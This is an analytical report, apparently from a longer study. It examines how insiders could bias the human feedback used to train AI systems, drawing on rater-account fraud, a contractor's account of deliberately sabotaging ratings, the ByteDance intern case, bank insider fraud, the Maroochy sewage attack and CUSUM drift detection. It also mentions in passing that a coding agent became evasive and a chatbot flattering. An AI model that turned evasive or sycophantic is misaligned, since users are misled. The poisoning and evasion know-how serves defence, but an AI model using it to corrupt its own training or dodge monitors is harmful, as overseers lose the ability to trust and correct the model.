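The operators can also switch the controller off. During the first 35 days, several of them phoned a member of the plant's staff to ask whether they could do so, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. At ENEOS, an unnecessary shutdown only uses some extra steam until someone turns the controller back on. In a system that learns from corrections, each one would also become bad training data.

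Physical protection at the ENEOS Materials plant doesn't depend on the learned model, because fixed rules limit what the controller can do and the existing alarms and automatic safety systems stay active. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", according to Control Global. These safeguards would also limit the damage from false feedback if ENEOS ever began to train on it.

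### Rater accounts for sale

ENEOS and Yokogawa staff worked on the controller in regular contact with each other, while chatbot developers buy judgements from thousands of people they never meet, some of whom are not the people named in the records.

AlgorithmWatch sent reporters undercover into the trade in accounts for Outlier, a rating platform. One WhatsApp group they joined had about 1,000 members. A man looking for people to lend him their identities said he obtained ten false accounts a day. In another chat, a reporter paid $70, and then $30 more, for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. The seller demanded a further $50 and never handed over the account. Some of the accounts on offer evidently don't exist, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to how many strangers are doing rating work through traded accounts.

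Some people do work through other people's accounts, though. The reporters also posed as an account owner who would let someone else do the work for 40% of the pay. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer, and all of them said they could get around the platform's location checks. One showed an account from Canada that he had used the week before. He said that many people lost their accounts for submitting poor work. If he is right, a quality check will remove careless strangers but not competent ones. That may be tolerable for most clients, but a competent stranger who wanted to bias the labels would also pass.

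Outlier catches some of this. One man who said he ran a team of workers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he couldn't work out how it had identified them. An American student who worked for Outlier in Germany said it had begun banning many more people. AlgorithmWatch asked the company whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly, but said it used fraud detection and monitored behaviour in real time.

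Business Insider looked at the same trade more widely and found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, according to the extract in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. Neither investigation found a buyer who wanted to change a model's behaviour, but they show that such a buyer could look for an account in an existing market, at prices that would not deter a company with a boiler-repair contract at stake.

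### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI, which owns Outlier, also had trouble with people working under their own names. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale programme in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary of Inc.'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contractors flooded the programme with gibberish, incorrect information and chatbot-generated reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024.

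A former manager who reviewed contractors' work told Inc. that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team, and there weren't enough people to track them down. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some whom Scale caught came back. Former workers also said that nobody checked whether contractors had the degrees clients required.

Scale's countermeasures were crude. Internal memos called for refusing or removing contractors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to recognise AI-written text. Banning a country punishes honest workers and may not stop dishonest ones. All six people who discussed AlgorithmWatch's offer were in Kenya, and at least two had been working through accounts from other countries.

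ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne as saying that the story contained many inaccuracies and that Scale had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. Inc. raised the possibility that bad data had reached Google but did not establish this.

Spammers of this kind want to be paid for as little effort as possible and have no reason to favor the same answer, so their errors should be more like random noise than sabotage. They could still help a saboteur, because a reviewer dealing with hundreds of people who submit nonsense has little time to look for one who submits plausible work with a consistent bias.

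### Contractors who let AI do the rating

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. Part of their job was to make the chatbot less sycophantic, a fault that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to cause. The contractors did not see users' names. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

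Some of OpenAI's contractors used AI to do their work. Cox found several who had lost their jobs for it, on projects that can include more than ten thousand people. He gives no total, though one contractor said there were "tons" of such cases. Another admitted to using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Other contractors catch them by looking for signs such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and tasks finished very quickly. The reviewers' written instructions forbid AI-detection software on the grounds that it is unreliable, whereas Scale's supervisors were advised to use it. The instructions also tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to reveal what made them suspicious.

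Most of these signs appear in contractors' written critiques of answers. An operator at the heating plant only picks A or B, so a reviewer checking whether he had thought about the choice would have little to go on except his speed. Asking operators to explain each trade-off comparison in a sentence would give reviewers more to examine, but it would take some extra time.

Mercor, an AI-training company that employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It removes people once it confirms that they have done so. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Cox.

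Another contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, described something closer to an insider attack. They told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

The arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose 300 people each supply the same number of labels on a subject, and honest raters pick the better answer 75% of the time. If one of the 300 instead picks the worse answer 75% of the time, the share of labels favouring the better answer falls to about 74.8%. With only four raters, it falls to 62.5%. The contractor also had no particular behaviour in mind, unlike a bribed operator.

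This is the most direct testimony of deliberate false rating in the reporting on these companies, but the source is anonymous, and nobody has shown that the alleged false ratings affected a model.

### No confirmed case

A brief search of news reports and the web up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of someone deliberately and gradually manipulating the human feedback used to train a deployed system. The best-known insider case at an AI company involved an intern, dismissed by ByteDance in 2024, who interfered with model training rather than submitting false ratings.

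Outsiders with something to gain have tried to poison deployed systems by corrupting the data they learn from. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) surveys attacks on classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. The most common form of poisoning that Bursztein and his colleagues observed was an attempt to shift the line between what a classifier accepts and rejects. But these attackers were not employees, and a spam filter is easier to check than a judgement about boiler wear, because people can usually recognise spam.

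The lack of confirmed cases would be stronger evidence that insider manipulation is rare if companies were likely to detect and report it. Suppose 50 insiders have each tried it once, and each attempt has a 1% chance of being noticed, confirmed and made public. The probability that no case becomes public is then 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the chance were 20% per attempt, that probability would be about 1 in 70,000, and the lack of confirmed cases would be strong evidence against there having been that many attempts.

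If a rater deliberately manipulated feedback, the public would probably not find out. A company can dismiss a rater for poor work without learning why the work was poor, and it has little incentive to announce that someone tampered with its product. Contractors often can't speak publicly; Cox granted his sources anonymity because their employers did not permit them to talk to the press. If the rater was using a rented account, the company may not even know whom to investigate.

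None of this is evidence that hidden attacks are common. Attempts may be rare because few deployed systems give an insider the opportunity. The most prominent industrial example, at ENEOS, does not appear to learn from its operators once it is running. In products such as Tab, each person's influence is tiny. The people known to abuse rating platforms mostly want money, which they can earn by working fast or renting out an account, without caring what the model learns.

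A company could estimate how often it misses insider manipulation by having a few trusted raters give deliberately biased labels for several weeks, keeping those labels out of the training data, and recording how many of the raters its reviewers caught. The estimate would help the company interpret its own lack of known cases.

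## Case files of insiders: methods, motives and time to detection

There is no confirmed case of biased feedback to study. The nearest well-documented crimes are frauds by bank employees, who also misuse access that their employers gave them, often by making entries that look like normal work. In 2012 CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with the U.S. Secret Service on a study of 80 frauds, mostly in American banking and finance. Insiders took part in 67 of them, and outsiders committed the other 13.

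### How CERT chose the cases

The researchers started with Secret Service files on crimes since 2005. They included an insider case only if the insider had used information technology to defraud an American organisation, which ruled out bank tellers who took cash from a drawer. They also required a conviction, a confession or similarly reliable evidence, and enough detail about the person's behaviour and methods. Courts found the insider guilty in all but one of the 67 cases.

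The researchers added news reports, court records and interviews with investigators. A trained coder entered each case into a database, using a codebook that defined every item, and a second coder checked the entry for missed details. This made the cases easier to compare. Because the study had no control group of honest employees, it can describe how fraudsters behaved but not show which traits predict fraud.

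### Five honest years, then 32 months of fraud

In the 47 insider cases where the researchers could date the main events, more than five years passed on average between a person's hiring and the first known fraud. The fraud then continued for almost 32 months before anyone detected it, and employers took nearly five more months to contact law enforcement.

If a dishonest operator at the heating plant went undetected for 32 months, the plant would deploy about 139 new versions of its controller. At five trade-off comparisons a week, he would supply nearly 700 labels on boiler wear. A background check at hiring would probably not reveal a bribe he accepted five years later. But an auditor could use his early labels as a baseline, because they show how he judged before anyone paid him.

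CERT concluded that slow schemes did more damage. Frauds that lasted less than 32 months cost an average of about $382,750, and longer ones cost about $479,000. The difference is only 25%, and the researchers acknowledge that the data show no definite correlation. The largest case, a loss of $28 million, must have been left out, because it would have pushed either average well above those figures.

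In the longer theft schemes, the employer lost less each month, which may be why nobody noticed. Every long scheme for which the number of thefts was known involved at least 18. One insider committed 756 in 47 months, or about 16 a month. The plant's operator gives about 22 trade-off labels a month, so a long series of small dishonest acts by the operator would not be unusual by the standards of bank fraud.

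CERT's later figures are higher. Miller (2021), in *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry*, puts the average time to detection in finance at 42 months. By then CERT had analysed more than 1,600 insider incidents of all kinds, and the average fraud among them lasted 38.1 months. The set of cases had changed, so the increase doesn't show that fraudsters had become harder to catch. A few very long schemes can also raise an average sharply. One manager in Miller's examples stole almost $50 million over nearly 20 years with about 250 fraudulent cheques.

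### Managers, accountants and everyone else

The 2012 study recorded the jobs of 61 insiders, about half of them managers. The median loss was $200,106 for managers and $112,188 for everyone else. The length of the schemes varied even more by job.

| Job | People | Average length of scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 31 | 33 months |
| All non-managers | 30 | 18 months |
| Accounting staff | 6 | 41 months |
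| Technical staff | 4 | 26 months |
| Analysts | 3 | 20 months |
| Customer service staff | 14 | 10 months |

The researchers suggest that managers lasted longer because they had more information and less supervision. Accountants were often both the first and the last people to check the books. Customer service staff did work that others could audit more easily. Some of these groups are very small, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern makes sense.

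An operator at the heating plant is roughly like a customer service employee. The engineer who looks after the stored labels is more like the accountant, because other people rely on his records to check everyone else. The experiments on language models also gave reasons to worry about the engineer first.

Collusion matters too, because six operators would have to act together to reverse a 70% preference for the fuel-saving option. In the 53 of 67 cases where CERT knew whether the insider had accomplices, 13 insiders did, but only four of them worked with another insider. The 2012 report also says that nearly half of the fraud and intellectual-property thefts in CERT's larger database involved several insiders, while Miller's CERT figure for fraud is 13%. These figures differ too widely for an estimate of how likely six operators are to conspire. The most common form of collusion in the 2012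 study was an insider working with an outsider, often to sell customer data. A boiler-repair firm that bribes one operator would fit that pattern.

### A fraud made of ordinary transactions

Most of these crimes needed no technical skill. In 57 of the 80 cases, the culprit misused authorised access or found a non-technical way around a procedure. Only six culprits had technical jobs.

Another insider was a loan processor at a bank, whose job gave her full power to read and change loan records. She took out two loans from her employer, totalling $39,000, which the bank's rules allowed. Then she used her normal access to increase the amounts several times and withdrew the difference. She stole about $112,000 in total. A court sentenced her to 18 months in prison and ordered her to repay the money.

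Changing loan records was part of her job, so a security system that looked for forbidden actions would have found little. A routine audit exposed her because her loan file was missing essential documents, which she had removed to hide the fraud. The auditors could see that something was wrong because the bank expected the loan records and the paperwork to match.

There is no paperwork to check a false preference label against. When the operator chooses B, the database records B, so the records show no discrepancy. Even if the plant required a written reason for each choice, the operator could invent a plausible one.

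Such records can also implicate the wrong person. One of the few technical insiders, a software developer at a credit card company, guessed a colleague's password and used that account to plant a backdoor in the rewards system. He turned about $300,000 worth of points into cash. A log of the account's activity would have pointed to the colleague. The heating plant's provenance record would have the same problem if operators shared passwords or left their terminals unlocked.

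### How the schemes came to light

CERT knew how the fraud was discovered in just over half of the 80 cases. Audits exposed 41% of these. Customer complaints, colleagues' suspicions and other non-technical means exposed 39%, and fraud-detection software only 6%. Fellow employees, none of whom worked in IT, made more than half of the discoveries.

The low figure for software may understate how well it works. As the researchers point out, software may have stopped other frauds before they did damage, and those would not have reached the Secret Service. Still, the figure suggests that a plant should not rely on software alone.

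Customers can expose a bank fraud because they know what their balance should be. In one case, a temporary employee stole 12 deposit bags over three months, which together contained more than $92,000. All 12 customers complained that their money had not arrived, but the bank began investigating only after the twelfth complaint.

Nobody at the heating plant is in that position. A boiler tube that cracks in four years might have cracked anyway. The plant can check how many labels each operator gave and whether the training data match the labels originally entered. Those checks would help against an engineer who alters the labels later, but they would not reveal that an operator had entered a dishonest opinion.

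Bank fraudsters also get caught because many of them have to keep hiding what they did. Miller describes a bank manager who moved money between customers' accounts for five years to hide what he had stolen. When he fell ill and went to hospital, he could no longer do this, and a customer's complaint led to an audit. An operator who gives false labels doesn't have to cover anything up while he is away.

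His fellow operators might still notice that he had a new car and a friend at the repair firm. In 85% of the 23 incidents behind the Secret Service's 2004 report, someone else knew about the insider's actions before or during the crime. A confidential way to report suspicions could therefore help the plant even if no statistical test showed anything unusual.

### What the case files leave out

The average of 32 months covers only detected frauds, almost all of which ended in a conviction. Some undetected frauds may have lasted much longer. Frauds caught in the first week may also be missing, because a bank may simply dismiss the employee. CERT lists several reasons why employers avoid prosecution, including the cost, the mild sentences and the harm to their reputation. The typical fraud could therefore be longer or shorter than the study suggests.

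The collections also don't show how common insider fraud is, because they include the people who committed it but not the employees who had the same opportunity and stayed honest. Miller's 1,600 incidents could come from a workforce in which one person in a thousand commits fraud, or one in a hundred thousand.

When a company audits its raters, the chance that a flagged rater is dishonest depends heavily on how common dishonest raters are. Suppose a company has 10,000 raters and uses a test that catches 80% of dishonest ones but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one rater in a thousand is dishonest, the test flags 8 of the 10 dishonest raters and about 100 honest ones, so a flagged rater has only about a 7% chance of being dishonest. If one in a hundred is dishonest, the chance rises to about 45%. Until the company has some idea of the true rate, it should treat a flag as a reason to look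 more closely, not as grounds for dismissal.

### Is biased feedback fraud or sabotage?

CERT treats fraud and sabotage as different crimes. It defines insider fraud as using computers to change, add or delete an organisation's data without authorisation and for personal gain, or to steal information for identity crimes. The typical fraudster is a current employee in a non-technical role who acts during working hours and continues for years.

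Saboteurs are usually technical staff with special privileges who want revenge. Common grievances include a missed promotion, a lost bonus and a new supervisor. Saboteurs often prepare the attack while still employed, and the damage appears after they have left. In 2012, CERT's database of more than 700 cases included 145 cases of sabotage, but the 80 cases in the finance study included only two.

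Sabotage can also be fast. Miller describes an employee whose supervisor told them they would probably lose their job. That evening, without trying to hide it, the employee sent malicious code to ten routers and erased the settings of nine. The attack took an estimated two minutes or less and cut off nearly all of the employer's domestic networks.

The methods of biasing feedback are much more like those of fraud than of sabotage. The insider needs a working account but no technical knowledge, and can carry out the many small acts required during a normal shift. The motive can be personal gain, as in fraud, or revenge, as in sabotage. An operator might take a repair firm's money, or might hope the boilers will fail after a quarrel with his manager. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers was attempting sabotage with a rater's ordinary access.

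The useful warning signs differ between sabotage and fraud. CERT found that saboteurs often had conflicts with colleagues, attendance problems and reprimands before they attacked. For fraud, it recommends looking for unexplained wealth. If the plant watched only its unhappy operators, it could miss a contented one who had taken a bribe.

Some insiders are motivated by both grievance and money. Miller reports that a systems administrator at a financial firm, angry that bonuses would be half their usual size, planted destructive code on about 2,000 servers at headquarters and 370 at branches. He also bought options that would pay out if the company's share price fell. The price didn't fall, but the company lost more than $3 million. A boiler-repair firm might likewise find it easiest to bribe an operator who already disliked the plant.

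Bank fraud may be a poor guide to how long biased feedback would last. A thief has to keep stealing to keep receiving money, and CERT found that fraud usually continued even after it had solved the thief's original financial problem. An operator paid to change the controller might be able to stop once the preference had reversed if the plant trained on all its old labels, because the effect would fade slowly. But if it trained only on recent labels, he would have to continue, which would give auditors more evidence.

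### The ByteDance intern

The ByteDance case involved code rather than labels, but it shows how hard it can be to trace interference inside an AI company. In October 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, said an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer. According to TechNode (2024), the company said this had not affected its online services or other commercial projects. It said rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs (the processors used for training) and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

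The following month, an internal notice dated the interference to June and July. It said the intern had written and altered code to attack a research project because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (申妈的朋友圈, 2026).

ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Insurance Journal (2024) called such a large claim against an intern unusual. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

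Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that Tian also had to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may already be included in that sum.

Tian and his former colleagues disagree about how much he did. Tian admits that he stopped or froze another intern's programs, but says this happened about five times in ten days. He says he wanted to stop that intern from interfering with other people's work and was not competing for computing power. Former colleagues say that the interference affected two projects over about four months, and three of them signed a written account. The court's award doesn't settle the question, because it was for breach of contract and not for the damage ByteDance alleged.

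According to the colleagues' document, training on a video-generation project kept failing from May to July 2024, and the team couldn't tell whether the cause was the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. The faults came and went, so a successful run after a change didn't prove that the change had worked. Tian took part in the meetings about the problem, according to the document.

On 30 July, the colleagues say, a team member happened to find strange changes in the code that feeds data into training. Login records showed that only Tian and the owner of the affected machine had used it. The next day the team found what looked like more sabotage code in Tian's personal directory.

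If the colleagues are right, the case combines features of both crimes. The grievance is typical of sabotage, but the interference continued for months while the intern did his normal work, as in many frauds. Biased labels would also be hard to discover the way this interference was. The team found code that should not have been there, and login records narrowed the search to one person. When a plant operator chooses B from his own account, both the label and the login look normal.

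The law may also be harder to apply to raters who give false labels. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (August 2026) reported what it called Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The court sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. A company that accused a rater of giving false labels would first have to prove that he didn't believe the opinions he recorded.

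## Insider attacks on industrial control systems

The bank frauds and the ByteDance case did not damage physical equipment, but insiders have also attacked industrial plants. The first widely known case happened in 2000 in Maroochy Shire, a coastal district of Queensland, Australia, where a contractor's former engineer interfered with the council's sewage pumps for about three months. He sent commands to the pumps and did not corrupt any training data. Still, the staff had to find out whether a person was making their equipment behave oddly, and staff at the heating plant could face the same question.

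### Vitek Boden and the sewage pumps

Maroochy had 142 sewage pumping stations. A small computer at each one ran the pumps, sent alarms and received instructions from a central computer over a private radio network. Hunter Watertech, a contractor, had installed the system. Vitek Boden had been the company's site supervisor there for about two years when he resigned on 3 December 1999 after a disagreement with the company. He then asked the council for a job, and it turned him down in January 2000.

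In 2008, Abrams and Weiss used the court record to reconstruct Boden's actions in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. They call him the "ultimate insider", although he never worked for the council. After resigning, he still had a pumping-station computer and a two-way radio belonging to Hunter Watertech, and a laptop with the company's configuration software. The council had no cyber security defences. Cancelling a password would not have ended Boden's access, because it came from equipment and knowledge.

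### From the first faults to the arrest

In late January, pumps began to stop or keep running for no apparent reason, and some alarms never reached the central computer. Staff had previously recorded no more than three or four faults a day, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The report attributes the January faults to Boden, but the court made no such finding. The charges against him covered a period starting on 9 February, and Abrams and Weiss date the acts behind his convictions from about 28 February.

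The utility's operations coordinator later told a conference that staff first suspected interference from a neighbouring control system or poorly implemented software (Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*). Either was plausible in a newly installed system. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked it thoroughly, and workers inspected pipes and valves without finding anything wrong. The system kept no detailed log, so engineers could see little beyond messages such as "pump running" or "tank full".

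Reinstalling the software did not fix the faults. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the water and sewage systems, noticed that settings kept changing in ways the system could not have changed them automatically. He concluded that someone outside was using radio equipment to access the system.

In early February, Hunter Watertech began recording all the radio traffic. Its investigator, Mr Yager, found that the messages causing trouble seemed to come from pumping station 14. He visited the station and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed the station's number to 3, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March he briefly blocked the false messages, but the intruder shut Yager's computer out of the network for a short time and began using a different station number. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the utility recognized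 that day that it was under deliberate attack.

The attack continued after it was recognised. The central computer lost proper control of some stations, and the council sent workers to operate pumps by hand, but one station still overflowed on 26 March. Sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain and flowed into a tidal canal, killing marine life. The intrusions went on for another four weeks.

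On the evening of 23 April the intruder disabled alarms at four stations. Police stopped Boden's car at about ten o'clock. The more detailed account by Abrams and Weiss says he was under suspicion and surveillance by then. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the council had told police he was near its radio stations, and Computerwoche credits private investigators hired by the utility. The overview by Abrams and Weiss says the stop was luck and that an officer pulled him over for a traffic violation, which is probably wrong.

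In the car, police found a pumping-station computer set to the number the intruder had used that evening. Its serial number identified it as Hunter Watertech's. Boden's laptop had also started up and shut down at times that matched the attacks in Yager's log.

Boden argued that mistakes by council staff or malfunctions could have caused some of the messages. He pointed to three identical messages sent on one day from three different addresses. Engineers testified that maintenance workers had generated two of them while trying to repair the damage, so the repair work had left traces that resembled the attack.

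In October 2001 a jury convicted Boden on 30 counts, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. On 10 May 2002 the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence in place, according to the case history from Queensland Judgments. Abrams and Weiss incorrectly record that a court rejected his appeal in March 2002. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2003.

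### How much sewage, and how many intrusions

The best figure for the spill is about 800,000 litres, given in both Abrams and Weiss and the Queensland Audit Office's *Security of critical water infrastructure* (2017). That is roughly 2% of the sewage the shire treated on an average day. Idaho National Laboratory's figure of 211,337 gallons is the same estimate converted into US gallons, and it looks more precise than it is.

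Other figures are less reliable. Tofino Security's *Case Profile*, a page advertising industrial firewalls, puts the spill at up to one million litres. *Targeted Attack* (Ivezic, 2017) gives 264,000 litres. One million litres is about 264,000 US gallons, so Ivezic's figure probably has the wrong unit. Computerwoche mentions "millions of litres", but Abrams and Weiss describe only one overflow.

The true number of intrusions is unknown, and the published figures are for different things. Abrams and Weiss write in their overview that Boden drove around issuing radio commands on at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April. Their detailed account of the evidence omits this number but includes unchallenged testimony from a police computer expert that the configuration program had run at least 31 times by 19 April. The jury convicted Boden of 30 offences, 27 of them computer offences,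 and six of the 30 convictions were overturned on appeal. The figure of 31 program runs has the firmest support, but Boden could have run the program several times on one trip.

### Signs that people could have noticed earlier

Idaho National Laboratory worked backwards through the case to list what each group of staff might have seen. It found 16 signs from before the faults that prompted an investigation, and rated three of them easy to notice: the missing radio, the missing pumping-station computer, and radio traffic from a false station address. The table lists these with some of the later signs.

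| Sign | When someone could have noticed | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and pumping-station computer missing | By late January | Support staff checking equipment |
| Former employee's car near radio stations | From late January | Engineers, operators, managers or support staff |
| Pumps stopping without alarms, running on or locking up | From late January | Engineers, operators, managers or support staff |
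| Messages from a false station address | From early February, once logging began | Engineers and operators reading the log |
| "Faulty" station passes its inspection | Early March | Engineers |
| Sewage overflow and residents' complaints | 26 March | Almost anyone at the utility |

The false address would have been easy to notice with a suitable log, but the system had none in January. The missing equipment offered a better chance of detection. If Boden took it when he resigned, checking his equipment that day would have exposed the loss about seven weeks before the first faults.

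The laboratory already knew the outcome when it analyzed the case, and its analysis doesn't show how often the same signs appear without an attack. Contractors can lose radios and new control systems can break down for ordinary reasons. The inspection of station 14 was more informative because it ruled out the obvious explanation while the false messages continued.

### Access that outlasted the job

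On the evening of 27 March 2019, a former employee of a rural water district in Ellsworth County, Kansas, used his phone to log in to the treatment plant's remote-access software. He shut down the plant's processes and turned off one of its filters. The district had not changed its shared login details after he left. A customer service specialist at the utility said the incident did not affect customers' drinking water. It is not known how long the staff took to discover the shutdown or restart the plant.

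Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on this case, a companion to the one on Maroochy, lists 56 signs that preceded the shutdown. It rates 48 of them easy to perceive, mainly because the software would probably have logged the access. But according to the report, it is unlikely that anyone would have recognised the login as malicious, since several people were entitled to use the account. Those 48 signs would also have appeared only minutes before the shutdown. The district had a much better chance of preventing the attack earlier, on the day the employee left.

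In 2014, after Georgia-Pacific dismissed a systems administrator from its paper mill at Port Hudson, Louisiana, he connected remotely and disrupted the mill's systems over about two weeks. He pleaded guilty, and in 2017 a court sentenced him to 34 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $1.1 million.

All three attackers had already left their jobs. Revoking their access promptly would have helped in Kansas and at the paper mill, but this measure would not stop a current operator at the heating plant who logs in with his own account every day.

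### Commands compared with training data

A command to a pump takes effect almost immediately, and the Kansas attacker shut down a plant in one evening. A false preference label, by contrast, has no effect until the heating plant retrains its controller, and even then it is only one of many labels in the training data.

The Maroochy attack, however, lasted 95 days, according to Idaho National Laboratory. In that time, an operator who gave five trade-off comparisons a week would supply about 68 labels on boiler wear. Boden had no right to send any of his messages, so one definitely false message was enough to show that someone was interfering. But the plant would have asked for all 68 of the operator's labels, and any one of them could be an honest opinion.

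Visible harm was also of limited help at Maroochy. People there could see pumps failing from the start but took nearly two months to identify an attack. The failures gave them reason to investigate but little idea what to look for. At the heating plant, a few extra cold starts might not prompt an investigation at all.

The attack on Maroochy's pumps ended when Boden was arrested, and the prosecution could use that timing as evidence. The heating plant couldn't test whether an operator was responsible by suspending him in the same way. His old labels would stay in the training data, so he would not be cleared if the extra cold starts continued after he left.

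Recovering from an attack on a control system is less different from recovering from manipulated feedback than it first appears. Engineers can change a pump setting back, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that faults at Maroochy did not return to normal levels until October, about six months after police arrested Boden. Abrams and Weiss write that the problems associated with the attack ceased with his arrest. Both accounts could be true if the false commands stopped at once but left other faults behind.

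A plant that keeps old versions of its controller can restore one in minutes, but choosing which one is difficult. Suppose the plant learns in December that a repair firm has been bribing an operator since March. Restoring the March version would discard what the controller had learned from about 39,000 labels. With a record of each label's source, the plant could remove only the operator's 1,950 labels and retrain on the rest.

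The heating plant's one advantage over Maroochy would be that its operators could stop retraining as soon as they suspected the labels, even if they didn't know who was responsible. They could run an earlier version of the model that they trusted while they investigated. The council at Maroochy couldn't simply switch off its radio network, because its own commands used the same network.

### What the heating plant could borrow

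The simplest lesson is to collect equipment and close accounts when people leave, including contractors, since Boden worked for the installer and not the council. Abrams and Weiss criticise the service contract for leaving the installer's security responsibilities unclear. A company that buys labels from a rating firm should specify in the contract who closes a departing rater's account, and how quickly. The Kansas case is also a reason to avoid shared logins.

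The failed reinstallation at Maroochy suggests a way to test the "faulty equipment" explanation. If the controller starts choosing more cold starts, the plant could retrain it with the current software on labels collected before the increase. If the extra cold starts disappear, the software alone is not causing them, and the newer data are worth checking. The test can't distinguish sabotage from an honest change of opinion. The plant also shouldn't assume sabotage whenever a controller behaves strangely, since Cursor's coding agent became evasive and OpenAI's chatbot became flattering without it.

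Yager's renumbering of station 14 can be adapted to detect the use of stolen accounts. If the plant suspects that someone else has an operator's password, it can give the operator a new login and keep recording attempts to use the old one, while keeping any labels submitted through it out of the training data. Those labels probably come from the thief. This wouldn't catch an operator who biases his own labels, or one who rents out his account and passes on the new password.

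Logs need to exist before trouble starts. Maroochy began detailed logging only after the faults appeared, so investigators had no comparable record of normal traffic. The delay may also have weakened the utility's legal position. Queensland's environmental regulator was trying to prosecute it, and the utility had to reveal that it believed it was the victim of an attack, according to Computerwoche. Good logs would have helped it prove the attack.

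Seventeen years later, the Queensland Audit Office tested several of the state's water utilities and concluded that they were unlikely to detect covert misuse of their control systems promptly, because they did not always monitor activity on their networks. The utilities later told the auditors that they had improved their monitoring.

Yager's log was persuasive partly because Boden did not control it and because it matched a separate record on Boden's laptop. The heating plant should therefore keep its provenance record where neither the operators nor the engineer who manages the training data can edit it.

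Experts at Boden's trial testified that the intruder knew more about the system than even the council's technical staff were likely to know, which narrowed the list of suspects. Biased labels would not narrow the list this way, because any operator can choose B over A.

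## Statistical detection of slow drift

Any operator at the heating plant may honestly choose B over A, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from a single choice but much more from several hundred by the same person. A statistical detector compares those choices with what would be expected from honest work and raises an alarm when the two differ by too much.

A *stateless* detector judges each observation alone. Suppose an operator sees five gold items (comparisons with trusted answers) a week and normally gets 10% of them wrong. A stateless rule might flag any week with at least four errors. At the operator's normal error rate, that would happen about once in 2,200 weeks. If the error rate doubled to 20%, it would still happen only about once in 149 weeks, or nearly three years. Because the rule ignores earlier weeks, an operator who made two errors every week for a year would never trigger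 it.

A *stateful* detector accumulates evidence over time, so it would treat a second week with two errors as more worrying than the first, and a tenth as much more worrying.

### How CUSUM works

The standard stateful detector is CUSUM, the cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a score S that starts at zero. After each observation x, the new score is

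S = max(0, previous S + ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

Here p₀(x) is the probability of the observation if nothing has changed, and p₁(x) is its probability after the change to be detected. The logarithm, called the log-likelihood ratio, is positive when the observation fits the change better and negative when it fits normal behaviour better. CUSUM raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

Stopping the score at zero prevents past good work from hiding a recent change. Otherwise, five careful years would give the operator a large negative score, and he could make many errors before it rose back to zero.

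In the plant's example, a wrong answer is twice as likely after the error rate doubles, so it adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the operator's score. A right answer is slightly less likely, so it subtracts 0.12. While his error rate stays at 10%, the score falls by an average of 0.037 per item and keeps returning to zero. At 20%, it rises by an average of 0.044 per item.

The choice of h depends on how many false alarms the plant will accept. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), setting h to ln γ ensures that false alarms are at least γ observations apart on average. For an average gap of at least 1,000 items, h is about 6.9. An operator whose score was zero would reach that threshold after ten wrong answers in a row.

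The average delay before CUSUM detects a real change is roughly h/D, where D is the average rise in the score per item after the change. Statisticians call D the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the error rate goes from p₀ to p₁,

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

For a rise from 10% to 20%, D is 0.0444 and the delay is about 155 items, or 31 weeks. For a rise from 10% to 12%, D is 0.0021 and the delay is about 3,300 items, or more than 12 years. The plant would deploy over 600 versions of its controller in that time.

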